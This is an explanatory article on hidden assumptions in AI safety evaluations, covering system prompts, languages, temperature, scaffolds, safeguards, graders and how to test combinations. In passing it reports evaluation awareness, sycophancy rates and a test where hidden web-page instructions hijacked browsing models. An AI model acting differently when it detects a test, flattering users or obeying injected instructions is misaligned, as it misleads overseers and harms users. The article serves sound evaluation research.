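# Hidden assumptions in AI model evaluation conditions, and how real deployments depart from them

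## What an evaluation result depends on

In an AI model evaluation, someone sends a model a set of inputs and scores its replies. Developers publish the scores when they release a model, and customers, journalists and regulators use them to judge whether the model is safe or capable enough for some purpose. The models are mostly large language models, which take in text and write a continuation one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Training fixes a model's weights, the billions of numbers used to calculate how likely each next token is. The weights only partly determine the replies, so two people who run identical weights can get very different ones.

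Much of the rest comes from the evaluation conditions. An evaluation condition is any setting of a test, other than the model's weights and the test item itself, that could change the result. Deployment is the real use of a model, with the prompts, tools, filters and users that surround it, and its settings often differ from those of the test.

In an invented example, a pharmacy chain builds a customer assistant for its website on a general-purpose model, which it chose partly because the developer reported a low rate of harmful answers. The chain writes its own instructions for the assistant, opens it to English and Spanish speakers, lets chats run long and connects it to the order system, none of which the developer's test included.

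| Condition | The developer's test | The pharmacy assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions | None | The chain's own |
| Language | English | English and Spanish |
| Conversation | One question, one answer | Long chats |
| Tools | None | Order look-up |

The weights are the same in both columns. The pharmacy needs to know whether the low rate is.

### The path of a request

Suppose a pharmacy chain's customer has spent half an hour chatting about a late delivery and now asks, in Spanish, whether she can take ibuprofen with the tablets in her last order. Her question is a small part of the context, which is all the text available to the model when it writes a reply. The chain's software assembles this context, starting with the system prompt, a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the application, such as to keep answers short and send dosage questions to a pharmacist. The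 earlier turns come next (a turn is one message from the user and the model's reply to it), followed by her new question. The model keeps no memory of its own between turns, so the software sends the whole conversation again each time, and something from turn two can affect the reply in turn thirty.

The result also depends on the language of the questions. Before the US midterm elections of November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put the same voting questions to seven AI products in English and Spanish. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 32% of the Spanish questions ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14% of the English ones.

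To answer the customer, the assistant has to find out which tablets she bought. The model writes a request for an order look-up, a program runs the look-up and adds the result to the context, and the model then continues. That program is part of the scaffold, which some sources call a harness. The scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, splits up tasks, keeps memory and retries after failures. It can affect safety results as well as competence. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) tries to measure by how much, using 60,112 scored observations from six models in four configurations.

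Then the model writes. For each candidate next token $i$ it computes a score $z_i$, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

$T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each next word is. If two candidate words have scores that differ by 1, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of being chosen at temperature 1 and an 88% chance at 0.5. Its chance approaches 100% as the temperature approaches 0. A test at temperature 0 therefore records little beyond the model's top choice at each step, while customers using a higher temperature also get some of the less likely replies. Many models also have a reasoning setting, which controls how much working they write out before the answer.

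The last factor is the set of safeguards, meaning the filters, monitors and blocks that a provider runs around a model. They can stop the customer's question before the model processes it, or withhold the reply afterwards. Which safeguards run may depend on how the request came in. For example, the developer's own chat app may have some that are absent from its API, the programming interface that other companies' software uses to reach the model.

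In a test, the response goes to a grader instead of a customer. The grader is the person, rule or second model that decides whether the response counts as safe. A test can also look artificial, and researchers use the term evaluation awareness for signs that a model recognises it is being tested. Where that recognition changes the model's behaviour, the result also depends on how artificial the test looks.

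### What a score belongs to

All this fits into one expression. Let $m$ be the model, $c$ the conditions, $x_1, \dots, x_n$ the test items and $g$ a grader that returns 1 for a harmful reply and 0 for any other. The reported rate is

$$S(m, c, x, g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g(\text{reply of } m \text{ to } x_i \text{ under } c)$$

A headline that gives only a model's name and a percentage includes $m$ but omits the other three. The field's own guidance includes them. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, uses "evaluation protocol" to mean the choice of items, the format of prompts, and how testers query the model and score its outputs. In *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability*, Jo and Wilson (2025) go further, arguing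 that a score is an inference rather than a direct measurement and that its core assumptions often stay implicit.

The most direct evidence of how much $c$ matters in practice comes from sending identical questions by two routes. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, did this for seven systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, using the API and the matching chat product. They submitted the questions within seconds of each other and ran each one five times. Across nine benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), the API scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average, but individual results varied far more. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of siding with the user regardless of merit, Claude Haiku 4.5 did 28.4 points better through the API, while in some other comparisons the chat product scored higher. Rankings also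 differed between the two routes. On a social-bias benchmark, GPT 5.4 Thinking beat GPT 5.3 Instant 92.8% to 91.5% through the API but lost 90.8% to 93.9% in the chat product.

Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the chat products by adding publicly circulated copies of their system prompts to the API requests. For the five systems with such copies, the average size of the gap barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. The copies may have been stale or incomplete. The API and the app may also have served different models, since providers generally don't disclose which snapshot (one fixed, identifiable version of a model as served to users) the app uses. The study therefore doesn't show that settings account for the whole gap. Whatever the cause, a buyer who has only the published score may be relying on a measurement of something other than the product.

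The size of the gap also depends on which behaviour the grader looks for. In *Not the Same Protector*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave four models one message from a distressed person hurt in a fight, thirty times by each route. Through the API, no model asked whether the user was safe. In the text app, Gemini asked in 28 of 30 replies, Claude in 23, GPT in 4 and Grok in none. Every reply on both routes told the user to get medical care, so a tester who scored only medical advice would have found no difference. The comparison is rough, because the API and app versions of the models differed and the API received speech, or in Claude's case a transcript with acoustic measurements. Speech alone does not explain the result, though, because the models asked about safety in 4 to 22 of 30 replies in the voice apps.

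There is also no fixed correction for converting an API score into an app score. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat app as through the API, and it behaved better overall in the app. ChatGPT-5 behaved better overall through the API, but by a smaller margin.

The result depends on the items $x$ even when every setting is fixed. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, separates accuracy on the questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. The second is more uncertain. The pharmacy has a worse problem, because its customers' questions are not similar to the developer's. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) notes that a single score for a behavioural tendency is sensitive to the mix of situations in the test. For example, suppose a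 model gives harmful answers to 3% of dosage questions and 0.1% of all others. A test with 5% dosage questions would yield a rate of about 0.25%. At a pharmacy where 60% of questions concern dosage, the same model would have a rate of 1.84%, more than seven times as high, even though it treats each question exactly as before.

### When a condition is a hidden assumption

Every test fixes many conditions, and most of them are harmless. A condition is a hidden assumption if the test fixes it, the claim drawn from the test omits it, and changing it would change the result.

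Fixed settings are not hidden assumptions if a study states them. *All four leading LLMs talk more than they listen* (2026), which examined how models treat people seeking help, ran its advisor models at temperature 0 with a minimal system prompt, content filters at their lowest setting and at most ten turns per participant. It also notes that commercial assistants built on the same models may behave differently. Engineers of automated driving do this formally by stating a system's operational design domain, the set of conditions in which they designed it to work.

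Academic papers often omit details of how a model was tested. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) audited papers that evaluate language models, drawing on 18,574 records. They estimate that 52.5% of abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general rather than about the models tested. Of the papers whose full text they could check, 18.4% gave the date of the test, and of those on reasoning models, 21.2% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. These are mostly studies of capability in fields such as medicine and law, so the figures don't apply directly to developers' safety reports. They also don't show whether any of the missing details would have changed a result.

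Changing a setting does not always change the result. When Wang and colleagues varied the temperature and a related sampling setting for four models on two benchmarks, accuracy did not change significantly in any of the eight comparisons. For those models and questions, leaving the temperature out of a report would not have misled readers. In the same study, however, how the models were accessed did affect the results.

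Developers and testers can also disagree about whether a test condition affected the result. In the midterm election study, Claude gave wrong or outdated information in a third of its answers to voting questions. Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots' Voting Errors Before Midterms* (2026), summarising a story by the broadcaster NPR, reports Anthropic's objection that part of the research used an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The testers replied that they had compared Claude's API and web answers and found them comparable. If the comparison was sound, this is the right kind of reply, because it checks whether changing the condition changes the result.

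### Three kinds of claim

The right conditions for a test depend on what someone wants to conclude from it. They may want to show that a model can do something, that it does so at a certain rate, or that its safeguards withstand a certain amount of effort to bypass them.

Testing whether a model can do something requires conditions that bring out its best performance. One clear success shows that the model has the ability under the test conditions. A failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because it might have succeeded with better tools or a larger budget. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking skills in which raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget. OpenAI recommends reporting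 such a score as a lower bound.

A prevalence claim is about how often a behaviour occurs in use, not whether it can occur. The test therefore has to resemble the deployment, and the strongest possible setup would be a mistake because ordinary users don't have it. The test also has to be large enough. If a model's true rate of harmful answers is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. Reducing that chance to 5% or less takes 29 trials when $p$ is 0.10 and 2,995 when $p$ is 0.001. *R-BED* (2026), a proposed framework for judging evidence about AI systems, uses these figures. It accepts a claim about a rate only for the population, versions, time window and conditions that the claim specifies, so testing another 3,000 English questions would not help the pharmacy estimate the rate in Spanish.

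*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) formally analyses differences between conditions in testing and in use. It finds that prevalence claims, which state how often a model does something, weaken when the model behaves differently in the two, whereas a claim that the model can do something remains true of the conditions in which someone observed it.

To support a claim about a configuration's safeguards, a test must have that configuration's filters and monitors switched on and use an attacker with a stated budget. For its test of GPT-5.5's safeguards, the UK institute built software that stored a working bypass and reused it across turns and requests. Had it tested only simple prompts, the results would not have supported a claim about stronger attacks. Filters can also distort a capability test, because a refusal can be mistaken for an inability.

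The pharmacy chain's customers are ordinary people with prescriptions, so it needs a prevalence claim. There is little guidance on claims of this kind. OpenAI's guidance covers capabilities, safeguards and comparisons between systems, but mentions claims about a model's tendencies only in a footnote that calls for more work. The guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science excludes tests of tendencies, although it advises that a test for a customer-facing application should approximate real usage.

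*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) offers a practical starting point, which is to record the object, population, conditions, outcome and period, once for the test and once for the intended use. In the pharmacy's case, the object tested was a bare model, but the pharmacy's assistant also has access to orders. The population has changed from the developer's list of questions to whatever customers type. The period differs too, because the test ended before the model's release, while the assistant will run for months and its model snapshot may change in that time. The outcome may also differ, since a grader built to catch weapon-making instructions could well pass an answer that gives the wrong dose of ibuprofen.

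## Finding the test conditions in a published report

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests and their results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 is more than 190 pages long, and no single page contains all the conditions of a test. To find them, a reader can start with the reported number, then check the text around the table, the opening of the chapter, the general notes at the front and any older card that the text refers to. The reader can then list each condition in a separate table and mark it as stated, inferable or missing.

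### Two tests from the Claude Opus 5 card

In the card's summary, Anthropic describes the model's rate of harmless replies to harmful requests as high but gives no number. The table on page 52 shows that 96.34% of replies through the API were harmless, so about one harmful request in 27 got help that it should not have. According to the surrounding text, each request was a single message, the requests covered 16 policy areas, and Anthropic tested in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian.

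The chapter's opening, a page earlier, gives several test conditions a customer would want to know. Anthropic used no system prompt, combined the results with reasoning on and off, and left out its production safeguards, such as real-time probes. It also reports a second figure, 98.54%, for its chat app with a near-final version of the app's system prompt.

In the general notes at the front, Anthropic writes that, unless specified otherwise, all evaluations use the final snapshot and "include safeguards". "Safeguards" apparently means the model's safety training here, because Anthropic contrasts the tested model with a "helpful-only" version. In the later chapter, the word means the software around the model. Someone who read only the front notes would wrongly conclude that the production filters were running.

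The table below covers this test and another from the same card. In the other test, Opus 5 worked inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and refused 89% of malicious requests. "Missing" means Anthropic doesn't state the condition in its account of the test or in the general notes.

| Condition | Single harmful requests | Malicious use of Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Inferable: the final one | Inferable: the final one |
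| Production safeguards | Stated: off | Stated: off |
| System prompt | Stated: none (API), near-final app prompt (app) | Stated: Claude Code's own |
| Languages | Stated: seven, combined | Missing |
| Turns | Stated: one | Missing |
| Reasoning | Stated: on and off, combined (API); on (app) | Missing |
| Temperature | Missing | Missing |
| Number of test items | Missing | Stated: 61 malicious, 61 permitted |
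| Runs per item | Missing | Stated: ten |
| Scaffold | Inferable: none | Stated: Claude Code with its standard tools |
| Grader | Missing | Missing |

The gaps differ between the columns, so one table per card is not enough. The snapshot row needs care because the notes at the front of the card give only the default snapshot. For example, Anthropic tested the robustness of its cyber safeguards on an earlier one. It is a separate question whether customers still get the final snapshot months later.

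Some of the missing conditions could be in an older card. The Opus 5 card refers readers to the Claude Sonnet 5 card for its methods, which in turn refers them to the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The harmful-request section of the Sonnet 5 card doesn't give an item count or describe the grader either.

Text and numbers carried over from older cards can mislead too. In the Opus 5 card, the passage on political even-handedness still names Sonnet 5 as the model tested. On single messages about suicide and self-harm, the older model Opus 4.8 scores 99.21% in the Sonnet 5 card but 99.28% in the Opus 5 card. Anthropic attributes such shifts to routine updates of its evaluations. This one is tiny, but it is still safest to compare models within one card.

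### Recovering a missing number

Error margins can sometimes fill a gap. The Opus 5 card has a test on election misuse with 12 scenarios, each run ten times, which makes 120 conversations. In the chat app, the model behaved appropriately in 91% of them, with a margin of ±5 points. The usual 95% margin for a proportion $p$ measured on $N$ independent replies is

$$h = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

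With $p = 0.91$ and $N = 120$, this gives 5.1 points, so the card's margins look like ordinary 95% margins, calculated as if every conversation were independent.

Solving for $N$ then gives a rough size for the harmful-request test. The API result, 96.34% ± 0.16, implies about 53,000 graded replies, and the app result, 98.54% ± 0.14, implies about 28,000. We would expect roughly twice as many replies for the API, because its result combines reasoning on and off, while the app offers Opus 5 only with reasoning on.

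The number of distinct requests is still unknown. If Anthropic sent each request once in each of the seven languages, the 28,000 replies came from 4,000 requests. If it repeated requests, there were fewer. This matters because a model that mishandles a request in French is probably more likely to mishandle it in Korean. If so, the replies are not independent and the true margin is wider than 0.16 points.

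A combined score can also hide weaker performance in one language. If the seven languages had equal shares of the test, six at 97.4% and one at 90% would average 96.34%. The pharmacy chain from the earlier example can't tell whether that happened, and Anthropic didn't include Spanish, which some of the chain's customers speak, in this test.

Anthropic's description of the failures may be more useful to the pharmacy than the average. Anthropic attributes Opus 5's slightly lower API score mainly to replies about illegal substances and disordered eating that contained too much practical detail. For Sonnet 5, it mentions harm-reduction advice that sometimes included specific doses. A pharmacy's customers probably ask about doses more often than most people do.

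### What critics have found missing

Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, criticised commonly used safety datasets, which typically contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts, mostly short, single-turn and in English. Researchers also often generate replies only by greedy decoding (equivalent to temperature 0). The small samples alone cause a lot of uncertainty. If 75 of 150 prompts produce a harmful reply, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 42% to 58%.

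They were criticizing academic research, and the Opus 5 card avoids several of these faults. Anthropic tested in seven languages, ran separate multi-turn tests and apparently graded tens of thousands of replies. It is harder to tell whether the complaint about decoding applies, because the account of the harmful-request test doesn't include the sampling temperature.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, quotes a more basic complaint from the Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy about GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026. They objected that the system card gives barely any details of OpenAI's internal benchmark for hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), not even the number of test items. On launch day, OpenAI changed Astra's hallucination rate on its announcement page from 4.2% to 2% within hours,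 and later changed it back.

Without the number of items, readers can't judge how much such a change means. By the formula above, a rate of 4.2% has a margin of about ±2.8 points with 200 items and ±0.6 with 5,000. A drop to 2% could easily be due to chance with 200 items, but that's very unlikely with 5,000. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact model checkpoint, the scaffold and the run.

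The criticism is fair about the count, but OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) does give some of the context. Its section on hallucinations explains that the items are ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors. OpenAI warns that error rates on these items should be much higher than in ordinary use. That warning matters more than the item count for a claim about how common errors are in ordinary use.

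Another change on the announcement page raised the score of an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on OpenAI's version of a hacking benchmark from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI then told Forlini that the higher score reflected a reasoning level that is not commercially available for that model, and that it was looking into restoring the lower one. OpenAI also revised Astra's scores on the medical benchmark HealthBench in the card itself, nineteen days after publication, because the original tests were misconfigured. A table of conditions should therefore include the date of the card's version.

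### How three institutes got different scores

Even testers who record their settings carefully can miss one that affects the score. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes tests that the US, UK and Singapore AI safety institutes ran in October and November 2024 on the same open model, Llama-3.1 405B, using the same public benchmarks. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The US and Singapore teams used the same eight examples. Their scores still differed by more than five percentage points.

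The teams had documented their choices, including temperature and limits on output length, and their experts met every week, but they still had to share code and output logs and read the transcripts together to find the cause. They traced the differences to token limits and answer parsing. A token limit cuts off a reply at a set length, which can happen before the model reaches its answer. A parser, the code that extracts the final answer from the reply, can miss a correct answer if it looks for the wrong format. After the fix, Singapore's score rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%. More than 60% of the errors in Singapore's first result had come from the test set-up.

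On SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, the teams deliberately varied their prompts. The British team gave basic instructions and no examples, and scored 73.3. The Singaporean team added four examples and scored 77.5. The American team had the model reason step by step, spent extra time improving its instructions, and scored 82.7. All three are legitimate scores for the same model, so the institutes discussed reporting the spread across set-ups as well as single scores.

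Although both benchmarks measure ability and the model is now old, safety tests also need output limits and a way to score replies. For example, a reply cut off before the harmful part could be scored as harmless. The table for the Opus 5 card has no row for either setting, and the GSM8K case suggests it should have both. The case also shows why code and transcripts are worth publishing where possible, since no list of conditions will include every setting that turns out to matter.

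### What reporting schemes require

In its May 2026 playbook for outside testers, OpenAI recommends reporting the model, reasoning setting, tools, scaffold and safeguards. It also recommends reporting the budget in turns, tokens, attempts, time and cost, and the testers' checks for problems such as contamination (test questions or answers leaking into the training data). Language and temperature are not on the list. The number of items would come under a general request for enough detail about the tasks, and OpenAI mentions the scoring method only for comparisons between systems. Anthropic's harmful-request test would do fairly well against this list, partly because the list is loose about the conditions Anthropic left out.

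Two proposals from 2025 cover other details. STREAM, a reporting standard initially for chemical and biological tests, is more specific about measurement. It includes the number of items, the grading method, the model version and the number of runs. Audit Cards deal more with the people and process behind a test, such as who the auditors are, what access they had and whether anyone reviewed their work. An Audit Card would help a reader judge whether to trust a tester, but it would not replace a list of settings.

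NIST, the US standards agency, is preparing a broader guide, AI 800-2. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency released the initial public draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. The guide is voluntary and focuses on capabilities, and one of its three parts covers analysis and reporting. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, the renamed network of institutes behind the joint exercise, still linked to the draft in its own guide.

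According to the network's guide, Appendix 3 of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. External validity means that results under test conditions hold in real-world conditions, so a developer that tests only in English would have to justify a claim about performance in Spanish. Reproducibility would be hard to demonstrate without records of the temperature, test items and grader. However, developers report under the Code to the EU's AI Office, so a condition can be recorded there but missing from the public card.

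| Condition | OpenAI's playbook | STREAM | EU Code, Appendix 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Named | Named | Implied by reproducibility |
| Number of items | Implied by task detail | Named | Implied by reproducibility |
| Grader | Named for comparisons | Named | Implied by reproducibility |
| Language | Not named | – | Implied by external validity |
| Temperature | Not named | – | Implied by reproducibility |

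A dash marks a condition left out of this comparison. The table omits NIST's draft because it is not final, and Audit Cards because they mostly concern other matters.

### Results with and without safeguards

Anthropic reports the harmful-request test only with its production safeguards off. This is a cautious way to measure harmful replies, because filters mostly remove them, but it can understate refusals. In the same API set-up, Opus 5 refused 0.09% of legitimate requests on sensitive subjects, and any filter that wrongly blocked a question would add to that rate. The pharmacy needs to know both rates with the filters its customers will encounter.

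*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, argues that developers should always publish test results for a model both with and without its safety measures. It calls the version without them "pre-mitigation", meaning before safety training as well as before filters. Pre-mitigation results show how much harm is possible if the protections fail, and results with the protections on show whether they work. As an illustration, FAR.AI tested two older OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, which both answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly. But GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests based on those questions, and o1 with fewer than 15%. The knowledge test alone would have made the two look equally risky. This is only an illustration because FAR.AI had no access to the unprotected models and used harmless-looking questions as a substitute for testing them.

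The Opus 5 card gives a stronger example, Anthropic's test of whether malicious instructions hidden in web pages could take over a model using a browser. With reasoning on and no extra safeguards, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, none succeeded against either model. If Anthropic had published only the protected results, readers could not have seen how heavily Mythos 5 relied on the safeguards. The unprotected results alone would also have been misleading, because the product used in the test never runs without some safeguards.

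The main argument against full disclosure is that it can help attackers or spoil the test. Attackers can use a detailed account of what a filter catches to work out what it misses, and published questions can end up in training data. OpenAI makes its reporting list subject to security and confidentiality concerns, and the network's guide recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce contamination. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* also allows some secrecy, but it would have companies at least disclose whether a model exceeds a danger threshold set in advance and give government institutes access to the unprotected model under strict security.

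These are good reasons to withhold test questions and the details of filters, but much weaker reasons to withhold the number of questions, the temperature, or whether a person or a model did the grading. Anthropic omitted those last three details for its harmful-request test, and publishing them would reveal neither the questions nor a way around the filters.

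## Listing what a test left fixed and choosing what to vary

A report can only list the settings its writers thought of. Someone with the test code, or someone building a new test, can find others. They then have to choose which ones to vary, because there are usually too many combinations to try them all.

### Finding the settings nobody wrote down

A good way to start is to follow one request from the user to the grader and write down every setting along the way.

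| Layer | Settings to list | Where an unwritten value often comes from |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Exact text, including inserted dates or user details | Software that adds text before sending |
| Conversation | Language, length, number of turns, source of earlier replies | The format of the test dataset |
| Scaffold | Tools, retries, time and token limits, human approval | Defaults of the agent software |
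| Sampling | Temperature, other sampling limits, output length, reasoning level | The provider's defaults |
| Serving | Snapshot, numerical precision, hardware | The provider, often undisclosed |
| Safeguards | Input and output filters | The account type or access route |
| Grader | Model, prompt, parser, treatment of broken replies | The benchmark's own code |

The next step is to find the settings that the test code never specifies. The provider's documentation lists every setting a request can include, and any that are missing from the code run at their defaults.

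Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, are unusually open about their test conditions. They tested two small open models, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B, through the hosting company Together, with the temperature set to 0.2 and replies capped at 768 tokens. They did not set top-p or top-k (two ways of restricting the choice to the most likely tokens), the random seed, the stop sequence or the repetition penalty, so all five followed the provider's defaults. They also did not record the exact model revision, the hardware or the quantization, which is how coarsely a provider rounds the weights to save memory. If Together later changed any of these defaults or unrecorded conditions, the same code would run a different test.

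To switch off reasoning, their software also added a directive to every system message it sent to Qwen, so even the condition without a safety prompt had a system message. The comparison is still fair because both conditions contained the directive, but neither shows how Qwen behaves without a system message. A tester can catch additions like this by logging each request exactly as it leaves the machine.

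A logged request from the real application is just as useful, because comparing it line by line with the test's request shows how the two differ. For the pharmacy chain in the earlier example, the differences would include the system prompt, the description of the order look-up and perhaps a store location that the chain's software inserts. The comparison won't reveal a default that both requests share, but a shared default does no harm until it changes.

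These steps identify a test's current settings. To find ways those settings could differ, testers can borrow from the hazard and operability study, a method from chemical engineering. Engineers apply a fixed list of prompt words to each part of a plant. For example, they apply "more" to the flow in a pipe. Four of these words work well for language models. Here they are applied to the pharmacy.

| Setting | None | More | Other than | Later |
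|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | It fails to load | Ten pages of store policy | Another team's wording | Staff edit it for flu season |
| Conversation | No earlier turns | Forty turns | A pasted doctor's letter | The customer returns a week later |
| Language | Only a product code | Two languages in one message | Portuguese | A switch to Spanish mid-chat |
| Tools | The order system is down | A refund tool | A look-up of the wrong order | The order changes after the look-up |
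| Safeguards | The filter is off | A second filter | A filter built for English | The provider updates the filter |

Some of these cells will be impossible or unimportant, and a tester can cross them out in a few minutes. The rest are conditions the tester might otherwise have missed.

### How people really run models

Usage data can help show which of these possibilities are common. A company with a running product should look at its own logs first, and can even replay real conversations. Before launch, a company has to rely on published figures, which vary a lot depending on what they count.

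Language is a good example. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, analysed traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to hundreds of models. English made up 82.87% of tokens and Spanish 1.43%. But OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that more than half of active users on individual ChatGPT plans mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. Both can be right, because many OpenRouter users are developers, and one programmer who pastes in 20,000 tokens of code adds as much to a token count as 200 people who send 100 each. The pharmacy should care more about the share of people.

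Average prompt length can mislead in a similar way. On OpenRouter, the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens to more than 6,000 by late 2025, but programming drove most of the growth. Programming requests often exceeded 20,000 tokens, while prompts in other categories changed relatively little in length. Prompts of 6,000 tokens could therefore be too short to test a coding assistant realistically and longer than what most shop customers send.

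Public chat datasets contain actual conversations, so they can supply test items as well as statistics. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) collected 142,808 conversations that users had shared by public link. These averaged 4.62 turns, compared with 1.61 in WildChat, whose users got free access to ChatGPT in exchange for sharing their logs. The gap may partly reflect which chats people think are worth sharing. Length also varied by product within ShareChat, averaging 5.28 turns for ChatGPT and 1.41 for the search service Perplexity. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), which uses both datasets, warns that comparisons between them also reflect differences in geography and model version.

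Safety testers should check which release of a dataset they have. *Search Arena* (2025) drew on a version of WildChat that was filtered to remove toxic content and has 3.2 million of the original 4.8 million conversations. A tester who sampled from that version would miss many of the conversations most likely to produce harmful replies.

Tool use is harder to observe from outside, so the best figures come from providers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls made through its API. Nearly half were for software engineering, and 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. In Claude Code, new users let the agent act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% among users with 750 sessions. A test in which a person approves each action would therefore not reflect how many experienced users work. These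 figures are limited because Claude did the classifying and the sample gives extra weight to deployments that make many calls.

The access route also affects how much people delegate. In September 2025, Anthropic found that 77% of business use through its API followed automation patterns, in which the user hands over a task instead of working through it with the model. The figure for its chat app was about 50%.

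Averages like these can hide unusual configurations. For example, some programmers leave coding agents running unattended overnight in a "Ralph Wiggum loop", a script that sends the same prompt again and again until the task is done. The prompt typically tells the agent to keep going until it has met every acceptance criterion. For such an agent, a safety test that applies heavy pressure to reach a goal may be more realistic than one without pressure, though critics often dismiss high-pressure tests as unrealistic.

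For system prompts, *Prompts in the Wild* (2026) contains 57,500 prompts from application code on GitHub, though public code may differ from what large companies run. For subject matter, Rutgers University's *State of the Prompt* covers 3.4 million ChatGPT conversations from a US panel that agreed to share them. Health was the largest of 28 subjects and the main topic of about one in ten conversations.

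### Choosing which combinations to run

A tester needs to vary a setting only if it varies in the deployment, or if it differs from the setting used in a published test whose result they want to reuse. If the pharmacy always runs its assistant at temperature 0.7 with one system prompt and one set of tools, it can keep those fixed in its tests and vary what customers control. Five languages, three lengths and two turn patterns (one message, or the same content spread over several) make 30 combinations, few enough to run them all.

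A developer whose model will go into many products has more conditions to test. Four system prompts, 3 temperatures, 5 languages, 3 lengths, 2 turn patterns and 3 tool sets make 4 × 3 × 5 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 1,080 combinations. Changing one setting at a time from a baseline would take only 15 runs, but it would miss any failure that occurs only when two settings change together, such as a system prompt that works in English but fails in Hindi.

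Software testers use combinatorial interaction testing to choose which combinations of settings to run. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) describes it as a well-established method that researchers have recently started applying to language models. The tester picks a small set of runs in which every pair of values from two different settings appears together at least once. If there are 20 possible pairs of a language and a system prompt, the set needs at least 20 runs, because each run can include only one of those pairs.

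In this case 20 runs are also enough. Each cell below is one run. The digits give the temperature, length and tool set, in that order, and the letter gives the turn pattern.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 111A | 232B | 323A | 112B |
| Spanish | 223B | 311A | 132B | 221A |
| French | 332A | 123B | 211A | 332B |
| Arabic | 113B | 231A | 322B | 111A |
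| Hindi | 222A | 311B | 133A | 223B |

The design can miss failures that need three particular values together. In the Spanish row, length 3 appears only with tool set 2. If the model failed only when a long Spanish input was paired with tool set 3, all 20 runs could pass. Each run contains 20 combinations of three values, so the 20 runs cover at most 400 of the 706 possible combinations. Covering all 706 would take at least 60 runs.

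*TestifAI* (2026) explains that the method assumes most failures come from interactions among only a few settings. It is unclear how well that assumption holds for harmful replies. One quick check is to run a few of the 1,060 omitted combinations afterwards, chosen at random, and see whether their failure rates are higher than expected from the 20 runs.

The guarantee also depends on how the tester divides the settings, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) notes in its work on models that answer questions about images. Suppose the four system prompts come in two lengths, each with and without a safety rule. Treating length and safety rule as separate settings lowers the minimum from 20 runs to 15, but the design no longer guarantees that every prompt appears in every language.

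These designs also work best for software in which a bad combination fails every time. A language model may fail only occasionally, so a bad combination can pass a small sample by luck. The number of replies sampled for each combination matters as well as the number of combinations.

### How many replies a comparison needs

Suppose the harmful-reply rate is $p_1$ under one condition and $p_2$ under another. The usual approximation for the number of replies needed in each arm, meaning under each condition, is

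$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

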